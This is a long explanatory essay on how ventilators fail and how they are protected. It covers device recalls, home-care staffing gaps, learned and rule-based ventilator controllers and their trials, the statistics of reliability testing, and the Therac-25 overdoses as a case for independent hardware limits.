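ResMed's Astral ventilators, which many patients use at home, have a fail-safe state in which they stop ventilating and sound an alarm at maximum volume. In machines built before October 2024, a supercapacitor may leak over the years and damage nearby circuits, which can trigger the fail-safe state unnecessarily. The FDA's *Ventilator Correction* lists five serious injuries and no deaths as of 23 June 2026, and the agency classified the recall as Class I on 31 July.

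The alarm and the shutdown both work as ResMed designed them, so testing either would reveal no fault. The harm comes from assuming that stopping the ventilator is safe, which is false for a patient who cannot breathe unaided.

ResMed did not have enough circuit boards to repair all the machines at once, so it began with the patients at highest risk and told everyone else to keep using their ventilators. DSCC, a University of Illinois programme that supports children who need medical care at home, told parents in its *Important Ventilator Recall Information for Home Care Program Families* that fewer than 1% of the ventilators had failed, but that the fault develops over time, so a working machine could still fail. It advised families to keep using the ventilator and to have a backup ventilator or a hand-operated bag close by.

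An earlier recall shows a similar problem in three Philips models, the BiPAP V30, A30 and A40. Philips told Sleep Review that it designed them to sound an alarm and shut down if they cannot deliver the specified therapy. But MedTech Dive reported that this "ventilator inoperative" alarm can engage by mistake and shut down the ventilator. According to the FDA's *Continuous Ventilator Correction* (2024), the device may also restart by itself, stopping for five to ten seconds each time. After three restarts in 24 hours, it stops and stays off, though a forced restart may make it work again temporarily.

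Three ten-second pauses in a day interrupt ventilation for a total of half a minute, but the shutdown that follows stops it until somebody arrives. Shutting down after repeated restarts makes sense if the restarts are a sign of something worse than a stopped ventilator, or if the patient can manage without one. Philips may have assumed the second, since the FDA describes the V30 and A40 as not for life support. In April 2025, Philips told patients who cannot tolerate an interruption to move to another ventilator.

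Restarting the device can also be dangerous, because it sometimes comes back with its factory settings instead of the patient's. Suppose the reference lung is receiving 400 mL per breath at 20 cmH2O above PEEP. If the factory setting were 10 cmH2O, each breath would shrink to 200 mL, even though the device would appear to be working.

Making a protective layer more sensitive reduces missed dangers but causes more needless trips. For example, two independent supervisors might each miss one real danger in 1,000 and trip needlessly once in ten years. If either can stop the ventilator, only one danger in a million gets past both, but needless stops double to one every five years. If both must agree, needless stops almost disappear, but the pair misses about two dangers in 1,000. The first arrangement suits a machine that can stop safely. For a paralysed patient, it would be better for a trip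 to start another source of breaths than to stop the only one.

### When the hand-operated bag fails

Nearly every recall so far ends with advice to keep another means of ventilation within reach. Often that is a hand-operated bag, which can also be defective. The FDA's *Vyaire Medical, Inc. Recalls AirLife Manual Resuscitators Due to Manufacturing Defect* covers 6,633,173 bags in the US, some of which could deliver too little air or none. The company knew of 37 incidents, including two injuries and two deaths. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1064-2024* (2024), a copy of an FDA record, traces the fault to a bad mould that produced parts of the wrong size, so the bag's duckbill (a soft one-way valve) and the ring next to it could break or come apart.

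Vyaire corrected the defect in 2017 but did not write to customers until January 2024. Each bag is for a single patient, so a defective one could lie unused for years. It was a latent failure on a very large scale, and potentially a common cause of failure across manufacturers, because the same model of bag may be the backup for a Philips ventilator in one room and a GE ventilator in the next. The duckbill is about as simple as a protective part can be, which makes it easier to understand and test, but a bad mould can still make it defective.

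The protective layers worked better in recalled anaesthesia machines from the German manufacturer Dräger. A manufacturing error in the Atlan A350 and A350 XL can make the piston that drives the breaths fail, sometimes during an operation. According to the FDA's *Anesthesia Machine Correction*, the machine then sounds an alarm and lets the anaesthetist ventilate the patient by hand, while the fresh gas supply, anaesthetic delivery and all monitors keep working. Dräger had reported no injuries or deaths by 6 May 2026, though the FDA still put the recall in Class I. The FDA's earlier *Anesthesia Workstation Correction* (2025) traced the failures in the same machines to impurities from manufacturing and also listed no serious injuries.

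The Atlan loses one function and keeps the others, whereas the faulty V60 can stop delivering breaths and lose its alarm at the same time. That difference probably helped, but so did the setting, because an anaesthetist trained to ventilate by hand is normally in the room throughout an operation and already watching the monitors. The recall notices don't show how much the design helped and how much the anaesthetist did.

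### What the reports leave out

Recalls record failures, so they are a poor guide to how often the layers work. When a relief valve opens in time and the patient is fine, there is usually nothing to report. A 2017 notice about the Newport HT70 is an exception. Medtronic warned that the ventilator could reset and stop without an alarm. Of the 12 reports Medtronic had received, 11 involved a patient, and staff or carers moved all 11 to another ventilator without injury. Medtronic also said that an external nurse-call cable would still raise the alarm during such a reset.

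The same notice gives a reset rate, which recall notices rarely do. The ventilators reset silently about once in seven million hours of ventilation, or 800 years of continuous use for one machine. More than 14,000 were in use, so if all of them ran day and night, there would be 17 or 18 silent resets a year. The hours of use are missing for the other recalls. The 37 AirLife incidents amount to about one for every 180,000 bags, but this is not the risk of using a bag, because nobody knows how many were used.

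Counts of harm can also be unreliable. In June 2024, the FDA linked the Philips BiPAP recall to 65 deaths and 952 injuries. Philips told Becker's Hospital Review that it did not recognise these numbers (*After 65 reported deaths, Philips edits ventilator instructions*), and two weeks later the FDA corrected them to seven deaths and ten injuries, among 911 reports. A year later, the totals were eight deaths and 13 injuries. Philips's own count of seven deaths covered 12 years, and its investigations could not establish whether the fault had caused them. Many people on ventilators are very ill, so a death after a shutdown may have had another cause. But if a ventilator stops silently and the patient dies, the family may blame the illness and never report the machine.

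None of these recalls involved a spring-loaded relief valve. That mildly supports using simple mechanical limits as a backup to a computer, but recalls may miss valve failures. A valve that has jammed shut causes no incident until the pressure rises, and even then investigators may blame whatever raised the pressure.

### Who is there to squeeze the bag?

The instructions in the recall letters depend heavily on people. ResMed wants trained carers to monitor ventilator-dependent patients continuously, and Medtronic asks for their "constant attention". This is normal practice in an operating theatre, but it is a lot to ask of a parent at home overnight.

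*Analysis of paediatric long-term ventilation incidents in the community* (Nawaz, Page and colleagues, 2019) covers 220 incidents in England and Wales between 2013 and 2017, all involving children who depended on long-term ventilation outside hospital. In nine, a staff member had fallen asleep while caring for the child, and in six no staff were available. Backup equipment was missing in six, an alarm failed to sound in four, and parents doubted staff competence in 12. The reports describe clear harm to the child in 89 incidents, often an emergency change of the breathing tube in the neck.

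One child's portable ventilator failed 15 minutes into its use on a flight home from holiday. Her carers woke her and kept her awake so that she could breathe unaided. Because she apparently could not do without the machine while asleep, a ventilator that stopped when it failed was fail-safe for her only while she was awake. During sleep she needed a fail-operational ventilator, which keeps working after a fault.

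Training is also uneven, and a working alarm is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what it means. Nawaz and colleagues cite a survey of parents and nurses in which 63% did not know about the alarms for a dislodged breathing tube, and 52% did not understand high-pressure alarms. They also cite a finding that only 56% of hospitals that started patients on home ventilation checked afterwards whether the patient or carer was operating the equipment correctly.

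In Germany, nurses need certification and advanced training to work in home mechanical ventilation. Lipprandt, Liedtke and colleagues (2022), in *Causes of adverse events in home mechanical ventilation*, interviewed two nursing experts and sent a questionnaire to 11 nurses. The sample is too small for statistics, but it gives an idea of the conditions. A nurse is usually alone with the patient, and in rural areas an ambulance can take a long time to arrive. The experts listed a carer falling asleep at night among the causes of harm.

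Neither study shows how often a capable person is present when a ventilator stops, because neither counted the nights without incidents. The English and Welsh reports were voluntary, and Lipprandt and colleagues found no national register or established reporting system for home ventilation in Germany. Staff were asleep or absent in 15 of the 220 reported problems (about 7%), but the share of nights on which this happened is unknown.

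A lone carer is also a shared cause of failure, because the ventilator's alarm, the pulse oximeter and the bag all depend on that person being awake, within earshot and able to act. If the carer cannot respond on one occasion in 100, all three fail together at least 10,000 times in a million, compared with 51 for the paired layers calculated earlier. A louder alarm may wake a sleeping nurse, but a third or fourth alarm in the same room adds little. An alarm that also rings somewhere else helps more, provided that whoever hears it can reach the patient within a few minutes.

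## What do learned controllers do in ventilation today, and what limits them?

Nurses and doctors choose the size of each breath, the PEEP and the amount of oxygen, and revise these settings as the patient's lungs change. Busy staff often fall short of the guidelines. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only about 37 to 42% of patients received ventilation gentle enough to protect their lungs. This shortfall is much of the case for automation. Researchers have tried to automate two jobs. The fast job is to make the airway pressure follow a chosen curve within each breath, and the slow job is to choose the settings and adjust them over minutes or hours.

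Fast and slow controllers need different limits. A spring valve can limit the pressure if a fast controller holds the inlet valve open, but a slow controller that keeps choosing slightly oversized breaths may injure the lungs over days without opening the spring valve.

### Following the pressure curve within a breath

Today's ventilators mostly do the fast job with a PID controller or a close relative. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller repeatedly measures the error, which is the target pressure minus the actual pressure, and calculates:

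valve command = P × current error + I × sum of past errors + D × latest change in the error

Engineers tune three fixed numbers, P, I and D. The P term reacts to the present error, the I term removes an error that persists, and the D term responds to how quickly the error is changing.

The right tuning depends on the lung. Suppose a controller uses only the first term, P, and sends 0.04 L/s of gas for every cmH2O of error, with a target 20 cmH2O above PEEP. After one second, the reference lung has received about 324 mL, or 81% of the 400 mL it would hold at the target pressure. A lung with a compliance of 10 has reached 96% of its final volume, and one with a compliance of 50 only 49%. A larger P fills the lung faster, but real sensors and valves respond with a delay, so the pressure may overshoot the target and then swing around it.

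In *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control* (2021), Suo, Agarwal and colleagues from Google and Princeton University tried to improve on PID with a neural network. They connected ten open-source ventilators to artificial lungs with three compliance and three resistance settings. One of the nine combinations, a compliance of 20 and a resistance of 5, matches the reference lung.

In one study, researchers ran PID controllers on artificial lungs and added random disturbances to the valve commands, staying close to pressures they knew to be safe. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict the next pressure from recent pressures and commands, and used it as a simulator. They then trained a second network inside the simulator and added its output to the PID command as a correction. Starting from PID helped keep the second network from exploiting errors in the simulator.

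Suo and Hazan (2022), in a Google Research summary with the same title, report that the learned controller's average gap between target and actual pressure was up to 22% smaller than that of the best PID controller for the same lung. When one controller served several lungs, the gap was up to 32% smaller. The comparison was fair to PID because the team searched a full grid of PID tunings on the physical lung. But the gain may be small in absolute terms. If PID missed the target by 2 cmH2O on average, a 22% improvement would be 0.44 cmH2O, or about 9 mL of gas in the reference lung.

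The tests used artificial lungs, which do not cough and whose stiffness does not change during treatment, rather than patients. The network also controlled only the breath in, while a hand-written controller handled the breath out. Separate software aborted a run if pressure or volume passed a threshold, a tube came loose or the program lagged, and the ventilator had a safety valve in case that software failed. Aborting is safe on an artificial lung, but a paralysed patient would need something to take over the breathing. The PID controller inside the design is an obvious candidate. Engineers use the name Simplex for a design in which a trusted controller can replace a less trusted one, but Suo and colleagues describe no such switch.

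### Learning settings from hospital records

The learned systems that use patients' data do the slow job of choosing settings, mostly through reinforcement learning. This method trains a program to make a series of decisions that earn the highest total reward. The program receives a state, here the patient's measurements, and selects an action, here a set of ventilator settings. It learns a policy, which assigns an action to every state. Programs usually learn by trial and error, which would be unethical on patients, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from records of what clinicians did and what happened next.

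According to Wiki Journal Club's *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, VentAI (2021) selected breath size, PEEP and oxygen for patients in a historical intensive care database. A review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, reports better oxygenation and fewer harmful plateau pressures than with standard care, but this is an estimate from past records, since no patient received the settings VentAI recommended. DeepVent (2022) used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of settings that clinicians rarely or never chose, because the records contain little evidence about them.

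IntelliLung, a European project with 15 medical and technical partners, has come closest to bedside use. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their algorithms on data from 12,572 patients, covering about 1.25 million hours of ventilation in American and European hospitals. The algorithms receive up to one point for each hour that the patient's blood gases, blood pressure and heart rate are within safe ranges, and lose one point for each hour the patient is still on the ventilator. They also receive a bonus for ventilator-free days, the days in the first month or so that a patient spends alive and off the machine. Earlier systems mostly rewarded survival, which depends heavily on the underlying illness.

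The reward doesn't include airway pressure, so a policy that overstretched the lungs would lose reward only if the injury later disturbed the blood gases or kept the patient on the ventilator longer. Yu and colleagues include driving pressure (plateau pressure minus PEEP) in their reward, so their program can learn from the strain on the lungs before the damage appears in the outcome.

Yousuf and colleagues also limit what the program may recommend. It can set PEEP between 0 and 20 cmH2O, for example, and breaths between 3 and 12 mL per kilogram of body weight. In the version that groups settings into steps, six settings give 26,880 combinations, and the team removed all but the 1,870 that clinicians had used. This limit is simple, and the program cannot select a removed combination, but Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the records may contain unsafe choices.

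A combination can also be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. For a 70 kg patient, a breath of 12 mL/kg is 840 mL. This gives a plateau pressure of 19 cmH2O in a lung with a compliance of 60 mL/cmH2O and a PEEP of 5 cmH2O, but 47 cmH2O in the reference lung, far above the usual recommended limit of 30. *The “respiratory envelope”, an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* (2026) similarly criticizes current clinical practice for relying on separate fixed cut-offs for quantities such as volume and plateau pressure.

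### Estimating the benefit without a trial

Researchers want to know how patients would fare under a new policy, but their records only show how patients fared under clinicians. Off-policy evaluation tries to bridge that gap. The usual method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to estimate the value of each setting in each state. For a patient in a given hour, the model must satisfy:

value now = reward this hour + 0.99 × value next hour, with the new policy choosing from then on

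Yousuf and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes later rewards count for less. The model goes through the records many times until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. The policy's score is the average value at the start of treatment. IntelliLung's patients spent about 100 hours each on the ventilator, so the score depends on a chain of around 100 estimates, and the error in each one can carry into the one before it.

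A more basic weakness is that patients who received different treatments may also have differed in how ill they were. Suppose 100 patients have lungs like the reference lung. Clinicians give 90 of them breaths of 400 mL, and 63 survive (70%). They give the other ten breaths of 300 mL, and nine survive (90%). A policy of giving everyone 300 mL would then have an estimated survival rate of 90%. But if clinicians chose small breaths for the ten patients who were least ill, those patients might have done just as well with 400 mL, and the new policy might save no additional lives. Researchers can correct for differences in illness that appear in the records, but not for those a doctor noticed and never wrote down. The estimate also rests on only ten patients, so one more death would cut it to 80%.

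More records reduce the second problem but not the first. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, which its developers trained on more than 26,000 cases and also judged by off-policy evaluation. If doctors in those cases gave gentler settings to healthier patients, the first problem would remain.

The scores are least reliable for the policies that differ most from what clinicians do, because the model has the least evidence there and is most likely to overestimate. In Yousuf and colleagues' results, the clinicians score −8.83 and the three learned policies score −6.90, −5.42 and −3.02. The best-scoring policy also differs most from the recorded decisions. Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians would be most likely to adopt the policy that scored −6.90, because it stays close to current practice. The version now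 running in hospitals uses the method that scored −5.42, which departs from recorded practice much more.

Yu and colleagues tested the estimates against simulations instead of the records. They let several policies set the ventilator for 98 digital twins, computer models of the heart and lungs whose range of characteristics came from real patients in Aachen. A policy met the safety limits if it kept blood oxygen high enough, carbon dioxide low enough and peak pressure at or below 35 cmH2O. T-CQL is Yu and colleagues' own method, and BCQ and Double DQN are standard ones.

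| Policy | Score from records | Safety limits met in simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |
| Double DQN | excluded for overestimating | 22.4% |

DeepVent scores far above the clinicians on the records but below them on the simulated patients. T-CQL beats the clinicians on both measures, but its lead of about four percentage points amounts to four patients out of 98. Every policy met the limits less than half the time, so either the simulated patients were very ill or the limits were hard to meet together.

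Simulators have errors, and results from different simulators can conflict. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) compared seven methods in a different simulator and found that Double DQN outperformed physicians at meeting guidelines for taking patients off the ventilator. Yu and colleagues found that it performed worst of the methods they tested. The two teams measured different things, so both may be right, but a hospital could not choose a method from these results.

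VentPilot, which a team from South Korea and the United States published in October 2026, offers evidence closer to patients' outcomes. The team trained it on data from 3,002 adults, then looked at patients whose doctors had happened to set the ventilator much as the system would have. Those patients had 5.0 more ventilator-free days than others in a group of 283 from Seoul, and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, wrote a commentary on the study, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

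These differences are large, but nobody assigned patients to be treated according to VentPilot's advice. As Bihorac points out, doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easier to manage, and such patients come off the ventilator sooner anyway. The team weighted the comparison to adjust for measured differences between patients, but this does not account for unmeasured ones.

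### A live test with hidden advice

The IntelliLung team is now running its software on live data from intensive care patients. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to include 530 adults who need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The software calculates settings from each patient's measurements, but clinicians never see these settings and treat the patient as they otherwise would, so a bad recommendation cannot hurt anyone. The last follow-up is listed for December 2027 on Syfrah, which copies entries from a trial registry.

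The design can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as missing readings or sensors that report in different formats, but it reveals much less about whether the program benefits patients. The main result will be the share of time that the clinicians' settings fall within the recommended range. A program that copied clinicians perfectly would score 100% without improving care, and one that improved on their choices would score lower. When the program and the clinician disagree, the study cannot show which choice was better, because the patient only receives the clinician's. Theilen and colleagues intend the study as groundwork for later trials in which the advice does affect treatment.

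In the intended product, a physician decides whether to follow each recommendation. A program error does not disable the physician, so the approval is independent of the software in that sense. But Yousuf and colleagues warn that the advice may bias clinical decisions. If a tired physician accepts most recommendations without checking, a wrong one can get past both the software and the physician. The check is also weakest when the unit is busiest, which is when the software would be most useful.

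### Ventilators that already adjust themselves

Some hospital ventilators change their own settings without a clinician approving each change, using rules that people wrote. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators, adjusts breath size, breathing rate, PEEP and oxygen based on readings from a pulse oximeter and a sensor that measures carbon dioxide in exhaled gas.

The choice between breath size and rate shows how such rules work. Suppose that 150 mL of every breath only fills the airways and does no good, and that the patient needs 5 litres a minute to get past them. For the reference lung, three of the possible combinations are:

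| Breath (mL) | Breaths a minute | Useful gas (L/min) | Pressure to stretch the lung (cmH2O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 650 | 10 | 5 | 32.5 |

Large breaths overstretch the lung. Small breaths are gentle, but at 50 a minute they leave little time to breathe out. INTELLiVENT-ASV uses published formulas to find the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work, then corrects it as the carbon dioxide reading changes. An engineer can check each step by hand.

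Clinicians set limits around the mode. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol for heart surgery patients, limits PEEP to between 5 and 12 cmH2O and oxygen to between 30 and 100%. A caregiver starts the mode, and shifts the carbon dioxide target if a blood test differs from the sensor reading by 5 mmHg or more. While the mode is reducing support to prepare a patient for breathing alone, it returns to the earlier level of support if the patient stops breathing or the oxygen level drops.

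These limits are part of the same machine and use the same readings as the controller. If the oximeter reads too high, the controller may reduce the oxygen to 30% without crossing any limit, even though the patient needs more. The relief valve doesn't help with this fault, because the pressure is normal. The ACTiVE trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV excluded patients with unreliable oximetry, for instance after carbon monoxide poisoning, which can make an oximeter show plenty of oxygen when there is too little.

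Ventilation is less automated for newborns. *Model-in-the-Loop Simulation of Mechanical Ventilation in Neonates* (Pfannschmidt, Voigt and colleagues) reports that the available systems control only oxygen, and that carbon dioxide control was still a research topic in 2025. A premature baby's breath may be 10 mL or less, so even the space inside the tubing and sensors matters. The paper's simulation closely matched the pressure and flow measured in preterm lambs, but it did not match their carbon dioxide levels, which vary between animals.

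### What a randomised trial found

The ACTiVE trial compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with careful manual ventilation in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Its report, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), covers 1,201 adults who enrolled within an hour of starting ventilation. The investigators randomly assigned patients to the two groups, so unrecorded differences between patients should roughly balance out, unlike in the VentPilot comparison.

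Patients on the automated mode had a median of 16.7 ventilator-free days in the first 28, compared with 16.3 for those on manual ventilation, a difference that chance could easily explain. By day 28, 37.2% of the automated group and 36.5% of the manual group had died. Severe lack of oxygen was less common with the automated mode (16.0% against 21.1%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the investigators adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the trial, adds that the investigators could measure the quality of ventilation in only 13% of patients. In those patients, the automated mode kept the settings in a favourable range more often.

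The automated mode may have shown little advantage because the manual care was so good. Both groups followed strict protocols, and the staff were interested enough in ventilation to run a trial on it. The mode might help more in a hospital with fewer specialists, but we can't infer that from these patients.

The result is also a reason for caution about the learned systems. ACTiVE was designed to detect a gain of 1.5 ventilator-free days and found no clear gain, even though the settings seem to have improved. VentPilot's 5.0 days would be more than three times that target. An effect that large is possible, but it would be surprising from better settings alone.

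The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated modes, which seems too strong. The figures are compatible with a risk of death anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher in the automated group. The trial was also too small to detect rare faults. If the 602 patients in the automated group each spent about three days on the ventilator, they totaled around 45,000 hours. The Newport ventilator's silent reset occurred about once in seven million hours, so a fault that rare would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing in the trial.

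### Which limits are independent of the controller

| System | What it controls | Limits around it | Are the limits independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suo and colleagues' network | Valves during the breath in, on an artificial lung | Software that aborts the run, and a safety valve | The valve is, the software only partly |
| T-CQL | Five settings, on simulated patients | A training penalty for unfamiliar choices | No |
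| IntelliLung | Nothing yet, as its advice stays hidden | Fixed ranges, a list of permitted combinations and, in the intended product, a physician | The physician is, but the advice may sway the decision |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV (written rules) | Breath size, rate, PEEP and oxygen, on patients | Ranges set by clinicians, manual override and the ventilator's own protective layers | The protective layers are, the ranges are not |

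T-CQL's penalty is the clearest example of a limit that depends on the learned part. During training, the network estimates its uncertainty about a patient's state, and the penalty for unfamiliar settings grows with that estimate. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimate could later serve as a warning. But if the network assesses a new kind of patient incorrectly, its uncertainty estimate may also be wrong, and then the settings and the warning would fail together. IntelliLung's list of combinations is more robust because it stays the same whatever the network calculates, although a programming error could still bypass it.

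### What the medical rules cover

Regulators treat a device differently if it measures the patient's condition and adjusts treatment in response. ISO 80601-2-80, a joint ISO and IEC standard, covers ventilators for home patients who do not depend on them for immediate life support. Under its 2024 edition, such a ventilator has a physiologic closed-loop control system only if it uses a physiological measurement from the patient to adjust the treatment settings. Applied more widely, that definition would include INTELLiVENT-ASV, which changes the oxygen when the oximeter reading changes, but not IntelliLung, because a person decides whether to change the settings. A separate standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, and the FDA has issued guidance on these devices and on medical software that contains AI.

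A program that only gives advice can still count as a medical device. Theilen and colleagues develop IntelliLung under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation and IEC 62304, the software standard the Milano team also used to classify its programs by the harm they could do. That rating depends on the safeguards between the software and the patient. A physician who reviews every setting can catch a wrong recommendation, but if the ventilator applied the settings itself, something else would have to provide that protection.

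### Whether any learned system controls patients' ventilators now

None of the learned systems described above controls a patient's ventilator. Suo and colleagues' network was tested on artificial lungs, VentAI, DeepVent and VentPilot used patient records, T-CQL used records and simulated patients, and IntelliLung's recommendations are hidden from the staff. Learned control has gone further in insulin delivery, where researchers have tried a neural-network controller on people with diabetes. INTELLiVENT-ASV, the ventilator mode that does adjust its own settings, follows written rules.

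Industry appears to be introducing AI first to advise clinicians. In September 2026, Hamilton Medical announced a partnership with the software company Etiometry to combine its ventilator data with an AI platform. Etiometry (2026) says the purpose is to give clinicians information they can act on, and does not mention letting the platform set the ventilator. A commercial ventilator could contain a learned component that its manufacturer has not publicised, and this would be hard to detect because outsiders generally cannot examine the control software separately from the machine.

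## Why keep the limit non-learned, with its own sensor and power?

Before a learned controller could run a paralysed patient's ventilator, its manufacturer would have to show that it almost never fails dangerously. Testing alone cannot show this in a reasonable time. A separate limit makes the task much easier, but only if whatever makes the controller fail doesn't also disable the limit.

### How long a test would have to last

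Suppose the target is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, then:

chance of seeing no failure = e^(−rate × hours)

A controller that fails on average once per million hours has about a 5% chance of running for three million hours without a failure, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. A manufacturer that sees no failure in that time can therefore be 95% confident that the controller fails no more than once per million hours. The test would take about 340 years on a single ventilator. For 99% confidence, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives 4.6 million hours. A single failure during the test would raise the 95% requirement to about 4.7 million hours, even if that failure was bad luck.

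Running a thousand ventilators day and night would shorten the wait to about four months, but they would have to run on patients or on something very like them. Even if no dangerous fault occurred in the ACTiVE trial's roughly 45,000 hours of automated ventilation, the trial could show only that such faults occur less than once in 15,000 hours.

Ladkin adds two conditions that would be hard to meet with a ventilator controller. The inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test, and somebody must detect every failure. A hospital may admit patients unlike any in the test, and a breath that is slightly too large doesn't look like a failure at the time, even if a week of such breaths injures the lungs.

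Each new version of the controller also needs new evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli asked whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a typical aviation target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a network is harder to reason about than repairing a program, because it can change every number in the network at once.

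Simulation can speed up some of this testing. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing helps with systems that make few decisions. A program that chooses ventilator settings once an hour makes three million decisions in three million hours, and a computer could work through them in three and a half days at a tenth of a second each. Finding three million hours of realistic patient data is harder. IntelliLung's records cover less than half of that, and only under settings that clinicians chose.

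Engineers could also try to prove properties of a neural network mathematically instead of testing for them. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs take a great deal of computation and that the methods do not scale to the large networks in self-driving cars. A ventilator's network might be small enough for some proofs, but its engineers would still have to define a safe breath mathematically for patients whose lungs they have never examined.

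### How a simple limit shortens the test

A pressure limit is simple enough to analyse completely. A pressure of 80 cmH2O pushes on a relief valve's one-square-centimetre disc with a force of about 0.8 newtons, so an engineer can calculate which spring to fit and then test whether it works. An electronic limit compares a pressure reading with a fixed number. If the sensor can report 4,096 values, a tester can try them all, whereas a controller that uses the last ten readings has about 10^36 possible inputs, which is too many to test.

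A limit also has to work only when something triggers it, so testers can count these demands instead of hours of operation. By Ladkin's figures, 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the limit fails on fewer than one in 1,000. At one demand every ten seconds, that takes a little over eight hours on a test bench. The statistics work best for a device that returns to the same starting state after each demand, as some protection systems in nuclear power plants do.

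Suppose tests show that a controller causes dangerous overpressure less than once in 1,000 hours, and that the limit misses fewer than one such event in 1,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous overpressure that the limit fails to stop occurs less than once in a million hours. To have 95% confidence in this combined rate, the manufacturer needs about 3,700 failure-free hours for the controller and 3,700 successful demands for the limit. One machine could complete the hours in five months, whereas showing the same rate for the controller alone would take it 340 years.

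This saving applies only to the danger that the limit guards against, and it depends heavily on the limit and the controller failing independently. If 5% of the controller's failures also disabled the limit, overpressure would get past both about 50 times as often as it would with independent failures, by the earlier arithmetic for paired layers.

A second learned model would be a poor limit because it would be just as hard to test and might fail on the same patients. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot assume programs fail independently, even when separate teams wrote them. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) object for a similar reason to relying on a model's own confidence, a weakness of T-CQL's penalty discussed earlier. Their company builds systems that use fixed rules to check learned models, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Zheng, Ruchkin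 and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view from academic research in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They would place the learned controller under a runtime monitor, with a verified safe controller ready to take over.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which installed only 11 of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

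The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out and weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-rays, or magnets that spread the weaker beam for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a lethal dose in less than a second.

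The Therac-20, an earlier model than the Therac-25, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked it unless the parts were in the right place. In the Therac-25, AECL left much of this work to the computer. AECL's 1983 safety analysis ignored programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She corrected the entry within seconds and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets and did not register corrections completed within that time. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray settings.

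The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. The screen showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, another patient at the centre received an overdose because of the same error and died within a month.

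Leveson and Turner explain that the screen showed a low dose because the beam was too intense for the ion chambers that measured the radiation. A limit on total dose that relied on the same reading would not have stopped the treatment. The operator could not see or hear the patient either, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week when new students used the machine, because they edited the settings in unusual ways. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. Similar machines that share a fault but differ in whether they have an independent limit are rare.

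AECL was slow to add such a limit. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, so it redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable, and Canadian regulators asked for one, but AECL did not install it at the time. In January 1987, a different software error in Yakima, Washington, exposed a patient to an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, again with the turntable in the wrong position.

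The FDA then concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. The eventual repairs included the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, whatever the software does. That circuit still took its signal from the machine's ion chambers. A clinic in Halifax added a fixed chamber with its own monitoring, and the Yakima clinic was doing the same.

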